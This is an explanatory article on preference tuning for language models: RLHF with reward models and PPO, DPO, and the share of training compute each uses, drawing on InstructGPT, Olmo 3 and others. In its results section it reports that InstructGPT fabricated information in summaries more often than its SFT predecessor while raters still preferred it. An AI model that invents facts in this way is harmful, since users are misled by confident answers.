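# Why preference tuning changes language models so much for so little compute

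## What is preference tuning, and where does it come in training?

Preference tuning is a stage of training an AI assistant in which a language model learns from judgements about which of several answers is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, and all training after that is called post-training. Today post-training usually has three parts: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning; and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check (verifiable-reward RL).

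Preference tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the whole procedure for turning GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, into the instruction-following InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Yet the people OpenAI hired to judge answers preferred those of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 with over a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

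### One prompt, before any tuning

One of the prompts in OpenAI's announcement is "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with similar requests instead of an explanation: explain gravity to a 6 year old, then relativity, the big bang, and evolution. Pretraining only trains a model to predict what text comes next. On a web page, a line like that prompt may well appear in a list of similar lines, so more requests are a reasonable prediction.

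*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives other examples. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments. When asked about the purpose of a list in some code, it gave four multiple-choice options and picked none of them. OpenAI's researchers chose these prompts to illustrate this behavior, but they did not pick among the outputs. They add that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time, so the base model could produce an answer, but not reliably.

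Much larger base models behave in a similar way. Nathan Lambert, who has led open post-training work at the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example in his RLHF Book. He had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in its base version, continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush, correctly, and then ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a stray line from a search page and an encyclopedia sentence about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both outputs contain the right name. (Tülu 3 went through all three parts of post-training, so the contrast does not isolate preference tuning.)

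### Supervised fine-tuning

The usual first step is to train the base model on example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write them, and its SFT dataset held about 13,000 training prompts. The model still learns by next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but the text now consists of requests followed by good answers. For the moon-landing prompt, a contractor might write three simple sentences, and each update makes the tokens of those sentences a little more probable after that prompt. With enough examples, the model also answers new requests instead of extending the list.

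OpenAI's team made 16 training passes over this data. The models were already overfitting after the first pass by the usual measure, prediction error on examples held out of training, but the human ratings kept improving.

A demonstration shows the model one acceptable answer. It carries no information about which other answers would be worse, or by how much.

### The reward model and PPO

Comparisons provide that information, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the first widely used way to train on them. Developers have the SFT model write several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. OpenAI showed its contractors between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons. For example, a contractor might prefer a moon-landing answer that tells the child people flew up in a rocket and walked about over one that dwells on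 orbital insertion.

To train on such choices one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score $r$ and makes the chance of a preference depend on the gap between two scores. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

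where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, since only the gap counts.

A reward model estimates these scores. It is a language model whose last layer, the one that produces token probabilities, has made way for a layer that produces a single number. Training minimises

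$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they passed over. The fit can only be rough, because people disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some of them predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy.

From here on the method needs no further human labels. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT's PPO dataset held about 31,000 prompts. The goal of the exercise, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is

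$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The reward model is $r_\phi$, the collection of prompts is $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The first term is the expected reward. The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

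That charge is the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

You can estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the tuned model, taking the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, and averaging the results. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the SFT model splits evenly between two answers and the tuned model always gives the first, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If the tuned model always gives an answer that the SFT model gave once in a hundred tries, the divergence is about 4.6. If the tuned model gives an answer that the SFT model could never give, the divergence is infinite. Tuning therefore increases the divergence much less when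 it chooses among answers the SFT model already gives than when it produces answers that model almost never gives. The divergence measures only changes in the answers, so it does not directly show how many of the network's weights have changed, or by how much.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so a language model that strays far from them can get high scores for bad text. The penalty also keeps the language model's answers varied, since training without it might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into the PPO stage to keep the model's scores on public language benchmarks from falling.

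### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF with PPO has a lot of moving parts: the model in training, its frozen copy, the reward model, and a further network (the value function) that estimates how much reward to expect. All the while the model has to keep writing fresh answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the reward model, the value function and the writing. It trains straight on a fixed set of pairs. For any answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, let

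$$m(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

be the log of how many times likelier the answer has become since the start of training. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,m(y_w)-\beta\,m(y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. The other symbols keep their meanings: $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Set beside the reward model's loss, this is the same expression with one substitution: $\beta\,m(y)$ stands in place of the score $r(x,y)$. The language model's own probabilities do the work of a reward model, and $\beta$ still governs how strongly the starting model holds the tuned one back.

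When training starts, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the rocket answer and halves that of the orbital-insertion answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap inside the brackets is 0.14 and the loss falls only to about 0.63. The loss therefore still pushes the model strongly to change further when $\beta$ is small, whereas a large $\beta$ brings the loss down after a modest shift.

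Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. A simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding single-turn dialogue.

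### Where verifiable rewards differ

RLHF and verifiable-reward RL are easy to confuse because they can use the same learning algorithm, but their rewards come from different sources. RLHF uses a reward model trained on human preferences, so it can handle tasks with no answer key, such as explaining something to a six-year-old. Verifiable-reward RL replaces the reward model with a checker, which can score a sum or a program that must pass certain tests without human rankings. Lecture slides from Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* list the drawbacks of human ranking for these tasks: it is slow, expensive and inconsistent between raters, and in a long output it is hard to tell which step went wrong.

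The name dates from *TÜLU 3* (2024), an open release. Its developers applied SFT, then DPO, then verifiable-reward RL to Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and published a checkpoint after each stage. Olmo 3, a later open model, has a longer pretraining phase, with stages for targeted data and for long documents, but Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes the same sequence of SFT, DPO and RL after pretraining.

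Lambert's rule of thumb is that SFT teaches format, preference tuning mostly changes style, and RL with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks whose answers can be checked. He doesn't consider style trivial, and he argues elsewhere in the book that people underrate RLHF when they treat it as only a matter of style.

### How to count compute

Researchers measure the size of a training stage in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. When a language model processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so running the model costs about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. That pass costs about twice as much again, because, as *CWM* (2025) sets out, it needs gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Two plus four makes six:

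$$\text{pretraining compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this estimate and gives totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, or $8.64\times10^{19}$ operations.

GPT-3 can be used to check this estimate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, reports 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Multiplying their product by 6 gives $3.14\times10^{23}$ operations, and dividing by $8.64\times10^{19}$ converts this to about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the published figure. The estimate leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention typically made up under 10% of the total for models of that period, but its share is larger for very long texts. *ScAn-Bench*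 (2026) includes a term for attention but keeps the factor of 6.

The same rule gives the compute needed per token of tuning. SFT takes 6 operations per parameter, just like pretraining. DPO takes about 8, since each answer also passes through the frozen copy. PPO uses 2 to generate the answer, 2 to run it through the frozen copy and 6 to train on it, for a total of 10 before counting the reward model and value function. Preference tuning therefore takes more compute per token than pretraining, but its total is small because it processes so little text. InstructGPT used tens of thousands of prompts, compared with the 300 billion tokens used to pretrain GPT-3.

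Many published figures don't show how much compute preference tuning uses on its own, because they combine everything after pretraining. OpenAI's "less than 2%" includes both SFT and RLHF. Lambert writes that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used only about 5% of its compute in post-training, based on 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for pretraining. R1 made RL with verifiable rewards famous, so the 5% is hardly a measure of preference tuning.

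The same thing happens with results. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by updating only the post-training. We cannot tell from that average which stages produced the 13-point gain.

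## What share of training compute does preference tuning use?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports the compute used to train OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RLHF took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. SFT therefore used 0.13% as much compute as pretraining, and RLHF used 1.6%. The total of 1.8% is consistent with the "less than 2%" in OpenAI's announcement.

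Adding these figures slightly overstates the total. The 4.9 figure is for a baseline model that OpenAI trained for 16 passes over the contractors' demonstrations. RLHF started from a different copy of GPT-3, trained for only two passes over the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Assuming the same compute per pass, training that copy took about 0.7 petaflop/s-days.

Training the reward model adds very little compute. OpenAI trained one with 6 billion parameters and used it for every size of InstructGPT. It made a single pass over the rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Even if every prompt had nine full-length answers, this would take only about 0.25 petaflop/s-days, less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. Nearly all of InstructGPT's compute after pretraining is in the 60 petaflop/s-days reported for the reinforcement learning stage.

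### Most of InstructGPT's RLHF compute went on pretraining text

The paper does not split the 60 into parts, but its appendix has enough detail for an estimate. In the PPO stage, the model answered about 31,000 different prompts about eight times each, for a total of 256,000 episodes. An episode is one prompt, one answer and one score. OpenAI also mixed in eight passages from GPT-3's pretraining data for every episode, to keep the model's benchmark scores from falling. Each parameter update therefore combined 64 episodes with 512 passages.

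Eight passages for each episode makes about 2.05 million passages. The model reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time, so if every passage fills that window, the mixed-in text comes to 4.2 billion tokens. By the usual estimate, training on it takes

$$2.05\times10^{6} \times 2{,}048 \times 6 \times 175\times10^{9} \approx 4.4\times10^{21}\ \text{operations}$$

or about 51 petaflop/s-days.

The episodes take much less compute. OpenAI capped prompts and answers at about 1,000 tokens each, so an episode also has at most 2,048 tokens, and all the episodes together have at most 524 million. Training on that many tokens takes 6.4 petaflop/s-days. Writing the answers and running them through the frozen copy brings the total to 10.6. The reward model and the value function, with 6 billion parameters each, add only about 0.4. Depending on how much of this OpenAI counted, the preference tuning itself took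 between 6 and 11 petaflop/s-days, or 0.2 to 0.3% of pretraining compute.

This split is calculated from the appendix, not taken from OpenAI's own accounting, and it assumes that every sequence is full length. OpenAI seems to have assumed the same, because the results are close to its published totals. The parts add up to between 57 and 62 petaflop/s-days, compared with the stated 60. For SFT, 13,000 full-length prompts over 16 passes would take 5.2 petaflop/s-days, compared with the stated 4.9. Many prompts and answers are shorter than the limit, so the model probably learned from less text than these totals imply.

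InstructGPT is known for giving answers that contractors preferred, and the mixed-in text did little to produce that result. OpenAI also trained versions without the text and found no large difference in contractors' ratings. So about 85% of the RLHF compute went to protecting benchmark scores. Most of RLHF's gain in contractor preference came from the rest, which used 0.2% to 0.3% as much compute as pretraining.

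The percentage also depends on the size of the model. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3's. OpenAI gives no compute figure for this small model, but it went through the same number of episodes, with a reward model and a value function each more than four times its size. On the same assumptions as before, its RLHF took about 0.8 petaflop/s-days. If it was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, like the largest GPT-3, pretraining took 27 petaflop/s-days, and RLHF was about 3% of that. The "less than 2%" may therefore not hold for the model in OpenAI's best-known comparison. Even so, its pretraining and tuning together took less than 1% of the compute used for the GPT-3 it beat.

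### Later models

Most later reports measure compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that trains these models, running for an hour. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives GPU-hours for a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) gives them for a smaller model from the Italian company Engineering Group. Neither report separates preference tuning from the rest of post-training.

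The Allen Institute for AI has published enough about its Olmo 3 models to calculate preference tuning's share of training compute. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the number of days and GPUs used for each stage. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, later reported GPU-hours. The shares in the table are calculated from these figures.

| Model | What the tuning figure covers | Tuning | Pretraining | Tuning as a share of pretraining |
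|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2,664,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| EngGPT2 | All post-training | 4,000 GPU-hours | 235,000 GPU-hours | 1.7% |
| EngGPT2 | All post-training | 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations | 5.5 × 10²² operations | 0.65% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | Final DPO run only | 775 GPU-hours | 1,050,000 GPU-hours | 0.07% |

DeepSeek's 5,000 GPU-hours include both SFT and reinforcement learning, so preference tuning took at most that much. At the report's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, all of post-training cost $10,000 out of a total of $5.576 million. But DeepSeek also taught V3 to reason by training it on the outputs of a model from its R1 series, a technique called distillation. V3's total excludes the compute used to produce that R1 model. By Lambert's figure, reinforcement learning for the released R1 took nearly thirty times as many GPU-hours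 as all of V3's post-training.

EngGPT2 has two rows because its share depends on the unit. Post-training took 1.7% as many GPU-hours as pretraining (and 1.6% of the roughly 250,000 for the full pipeline), but only 0.65% as many operations. The gap comes from utilisation, the fraction of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. Engineering Group used Nvidia A100 chips, which can do up to 312 trillion operations a second. Pretraining averaged 21% of that speed, and post-training averaged about 8%, calculated from its published total. Multiplying 1.7% by 8/21 gives 0.65%.

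Ciarfaglia and colleagues expected the low utilisation. During post-training a model often has to generate text one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. The batches are also small, the chips often wait for one another, and the team stops to evaluate. GPU-hours are still the better measure of cost, since an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one, but they overstate the amount of computation that changed the model in EngGPT2's post-training by a factor of about 2.6.

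Ciarfaglia and colleagues estimated the operation counts for EngGPT2 from hours and average speeds. The rule of 6 operations per parameter per token gives a rough check. EngGPT2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only about 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters. With 2.5 trillion training tokens, the rule gives $4.5\times10^{22}$ operations, reasonably close to the published $5.5\times10^{22}$.

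Only the Olmo 3 row isolates preference tuning. Its 775 GPU-hours are below an upper bound that could be calculated before the count by stage was published. Ettinger and colleagues report that a complete set of DPO runs, each with a different learning rate (the size of the parameter updates), took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, so a single run took at most 1,152 GPU-hours. Pretraining ran for 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours, which puts the upper bound at about 0.1% of pretraining compute.

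The share is similar for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The final DPO run for its Instruct version took 225 GPU-hours, about 0.09% of the 247,000 used to train the base model and run a first round of SFT. Neither paper gives the utilisation for DPO. Pretraining of the larger model reached 41%, and if DPO's utilisation was lower, its share of operations would be smaller than its share of GPU-hours.

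SFT was more expensive than DPO. For the larger model the Allen Institute tried four learning rates in parallel, on 256 GPUs each, for 36 hours. That is 9,216 GPU-hours per run, eight times the ceiling for a DPO run. And DPO made up only 11% of the 7,128 GPU-hours that the Instruct version needed after it branched off from the reasoning version, called Think. (Verifiable-reward RL for Think took far more.)

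Answer length also greatly affects how much compute DPO uses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used Olmo 3's DPO settings but cut the maximum length to about 2,000 tokens, which left 87% of the answers complete and made training nine times faster. Each run took 5 hours on six of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 30 GPU-hours. A developer can therefore change DPO's share of compute severalfold by adjusting one setting, while keeping most of the data the same.

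Other 2026 reports break down post-training compute by stage, but their models start from another developer's base model, so they give no share of the original pretraining. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 327 GPU-hours for continued pretraining, SFT and preference tuning combined, less than a fifth of what the verifiable-reward RL took. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 17,200 GPU-hours for SFT, nearly a third of a total of some 53,000, and lists no preference-tuning stage. Post-training as a whole can therefore take a substantial share of a developer's compute, and the very small shares are for preference tuning alone.

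### What the shares leave out

All these figures describe final runs, which produced the released models. Developers make many other runs before they settle on a recipe, and unusually many for preference tuning. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues also counted the experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings. The four final DPO runs, for Instruct and Think at both sizes, took 1,947 GPU-hours. Developing the DPO stage took another 65,322, more than 33 times as many. In pretraining, the ratio of development to final training was about 2 to 1.

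The difference makes sense because a team can test pretraining ideas only at small scale before committing to a run of a million GPU-hours, whereas a DPO run finishes within a day and is easy to repeat with another dataset or learning rate. DPO took 0.13% of the GPU-hours for the whole Olmo 3 family if we count only final runs, and 0.8% if we include development in both the DPO figure and the total.

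Final runs also account for a minority of commercial developers' spending on research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that their share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. These estimates have wide margins of error and measure money rather than computation, and experiments probably use chips less efficiently than final runs do. They also don't divide the rest of the spending between pretraining and tuning, so we don't know whether preference tuning takes a larger share of the total at these companies, as it did for Olmo 3.

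OpenAI also ran hyperparameter searches for InstructGPT, including trials of five learning rates for the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. If every trial ran to the end, the five together took about 25 petaflop/s-days, at least twice the estimate for the RLHF episodes. OpenAI writes that the whole effort, including data collection and experimental runs, was a fraction of what it spent on GPT-3, but the only compute figures it gives in support, 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days, are for single training runs.

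Developers also have to test each candidate, and on small models this can take longer than training. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) examines how the best DPO settings change with model size, which required far more runs than a developer would need for one model. Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, training took 6,723 GPU-hours and evaluation took 2,603. On the smallest model, evaluation took 410 GPU-hours and training took 234. These totals include only completed jobs and exclude the earlier SFT.

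Crashes and failures add time and compute. Ettinger and colleagues report that DPO for the larger Olmo 3 took several days because the cluster was unstable, although the runs themselves needed about 18 hours. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days between the start of pretraining and the evaluation of the first Think model, a much larger share than it took of the GPU-hours. For CantoneseLLM v2, failed attempts raised the total for the reinforcement-learning stage from 1,697 GPU-hours to 2,472.

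Generating the answers that a model learns from also takes compute. InstructGPT needed little of it. Even if the largest model had written nine full-length answers to each of the 33,000 ranking prompts, this would have taken a little over 1 petaflop/s-day. Developers now often use other models to write much larger amounts of training data. The Allen Institute used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate data for SFT and DPO and to filter prompts for reinforcement learning. Frontier's AMD chips are slower than the Nvidia H100s that trained Olmo 3, so data generation and training can be compared by estimated emissions but not by GPU-hours. Generating the data caused an estimated 675 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs, including pretraining. Morrison and colleagues do not say how much of the data generation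 was for DPO.

If models wrote even a modest part of the data for Olmo 3's preference tuning, producing that data took many times more compute than the tuning. Pretraining the models that write such data also took compute, which no developer counts in preference tuning's share. Preference tuning can use so little compute partly because other models have already done compute-intensive work.

Counts of operations or GPU-hours don't include the human work of judging outputs. OpenAI screened its contractors, wrote instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. To save money, it paid only one person to judge most comparisons, though it considered several opinions useful for finding out where people disagree. The InstructGPT paper does not report what the labels cost. The compute share therefore shows how little computation preference tuning needs once the judgements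 exist, not its full cost.

### The European one-third rule

The European Union uses a share of training compute to decide who is responsible for a modified model. Its AI Act places duties, such as documenting how a model was trained, on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover companies that modify another company's model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and its duties then cover only the modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk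 and a third of $10^{23}$ for others, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The original developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). An outside company that had turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT would have used about a nineteenth of the compute allowed before it became a provider. It could run DPO on a model like Olmo 3 32B more than 400 times before reaching the limit. Freshfields describes the threshold as a sign of a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The threshold is a poor sign of such change in preference tuning, because a company can change how a model behaves toward every user while staying far below it.

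## How large are the behavioural gains?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 3 points. Both models have 175 billion parameters. Contractors also preferred the InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the same GPT-3, but the paper gives no percentage for that result. People sometimes mistakenly quote the 85% for this smaller model.

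### The judges and the prompts

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured how well candidates recognised sensitive or harmful content and how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. Nineteen contractors later answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree.

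The same team produced the training data and did the main evaluation, so InstructGPT might have learned only what these particular people liked. To check, OpenAI hired a second group that had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. Its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% in the first group. But both groups came from the same two companies, so the check is weak evidence about people in general.

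Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers under somewhat different criteria from those used to train it. When they ranked answers for the training data, OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks.

Customers had typed the test prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI had kept these customers' prompts out of the training data. In a related set of prompts, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions. Most public benchmarks at the time emphasized classification and question answering instead.

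The customers were using an early version of InstructGPT, so they wrote their prompts as instructions, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were much the same, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than in the first comparison.

### A good prompt closes about half the gap

OpenAI also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a passage placed before the user's request that shows the model how to respond to instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team kept the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. GPT-3 did much better with this prompt, but contractors still preferred the largest InstructGPT 71% of the time, give or take 4 points. They also still preferred the small InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

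For most other comparisons, contractors judged each model's answers against those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which OpenAI chose as the baseline because its performance was near the middle. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 at all three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). The models trained with RLHF ranked highest, followed by the SFT models, GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and GPT-3 without it.

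Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 73.4% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. This measures the effect of preference tuning better than the 85% win rate against GPT-3, because the SFT model had already learned to answer requests.

The Bradley-Terry model puts these results on one scale by converting each win rate into a gap between two scores. A win rate of 85% corresponds to a gap of 1.73, and 73.4% to a gap of 1.01. On this scale, preference tuning accounts for nearly 60% of the total gain over GPT-3, and SFT for the rest. The few-shot prompt produces a gain of 0.84, about half the total, without any training.

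This split is rough. It attributes slightly more of the gain to the prompt than to SFT, but SFT comes out ahead in the contractors' ratings. The margins of error are wide enough to explain this discrepancy. RLHF also started from a different SFT model, trained for fewer passes than the one used for comparison.

OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks written as instructions. Each model trained on nearly 900,000 examples, while the SFT model trained on 13,000 demonstrations, going through them 16 times. Contractors rated the FLAN and T0 models about as highly as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and below the SFT model. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. More tuning therefore didn't produce a larger gain when the data looked little like customers' requests.

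### SFT and RLHF change different behaviours

InstructGPT's results on public tests further separate the effects of the two stages. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models. The RLHF column is for the version trained without the extra pretraining text, and the last column is for InstructGPT itself, which was trained with it.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
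|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers, scored automatically | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| Toxicity when asked to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity with no such request | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity when asked to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Winogender: entropy in bits (higher means less bias) | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |

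When people judged answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions meant to elicit common myths, the improvement from RLHF was small but statistically significant. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Under automatic scoring, SFT barely changes the score and RLHF nearly triples it, but the InstructGPT paper's acknowledgements credit two colleagues with pointing out that this scoring overstated the gains from RLHF. The preprint's claim that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3 became "more often" in the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

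Toxicity shows a different pattern. OpenAI reports that InstructGPT produces about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. In the automatic scores for the largest models, SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without that request, InstructGPT is no less toxic than GPT-3. When asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT is much more toxic than GPT-3, while the SFT model is slightly less toxic. RLHF seems to have made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive.

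The contractors' own toxicity ratings showed the same difference between prompts with and without the request for respect. They rated the SFT model least toxic but also liked its continuations least. OpenAI's researchers suggest that its answers may have been very short or degenerate.

InstructGPT was not significantly less biased than GPT-3. Winogender, one of the two tests, measures how evenly a model divides its probability between two sentences that differ only in gender, such as a mechanic saying that "he" or "she" had finished a repair. An even split gives an entropy of 1 bit. SFT made the split less even, as did RLHF without the extra pretraining text. InstructGPT's score is almost identical to GPT-3's, which suggests that the pretraining text restored the original balance. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT scored 0.696 and GPT-3 scored 0.796, so InstructGPT was more biased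 by this measure.

OpenAI also had contractors check the models' answers to customers' prompts for sexual or violent content, abuse, and insults to protected groups. InstructGPT did not improve significantly on GPT-3 on these measures, because both models rarely produced such content.

On tasks where the answer should use only information from a supplied text, such as summarisation, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI's announcement gives rates of 17% for InstructGPT, 41% for GPT-3 and 8% for the SFT model. On these figures, SFT produced the whole improvement and RLHF then reversed part of it. If the SFT model's answers were also shorter on these tasks, it had fewer chances to make something up.

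InstructGPT made up facts more often than the SFT model, but contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers. People judge an answer on everything they notice about it, so one flaw can become more common while the overall rating improves.

### Preference tuning in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute built Olmo 3's DPO data to serve broader aims than InstructGPT's comparisons. It designed the post-training data for Think, the reasoning version, to improve mathematics, code, instruction following and general conversation. Ettinger and colleagues report gains from SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They write that DPO improved the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve and prepared the model for the reinforcement learning that followed.

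The Instruct version answers without writing out its reasoning first. The Allen Institute used DPO partly to improve how this version interacts with users. The institute included multi-turn conversations in the training data and adjusted the lengths of the answers to encourage concise ones. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's core skills, and its answers stayed short.

Preference tuning in Olmo 3 therefore affects more than tone or politeness. It also obscures how much each training stage contributes. If DPO makes the later reinforcement learning more effective, some of the final stage's gain depends on DPO, and comparing scores before and after each stage doesn't show this.

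### How much pretraining would give the same gain?

A win rate of 85% does not show how much compute would be needed to reach the same result by pretraining alone. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate this with a measure they call compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model pretrained with compute $C$ gets a certain score, and tuning raises that score. Let $C'$ be the pretraining compute with which an untuned model would reach the higher score. Then

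$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

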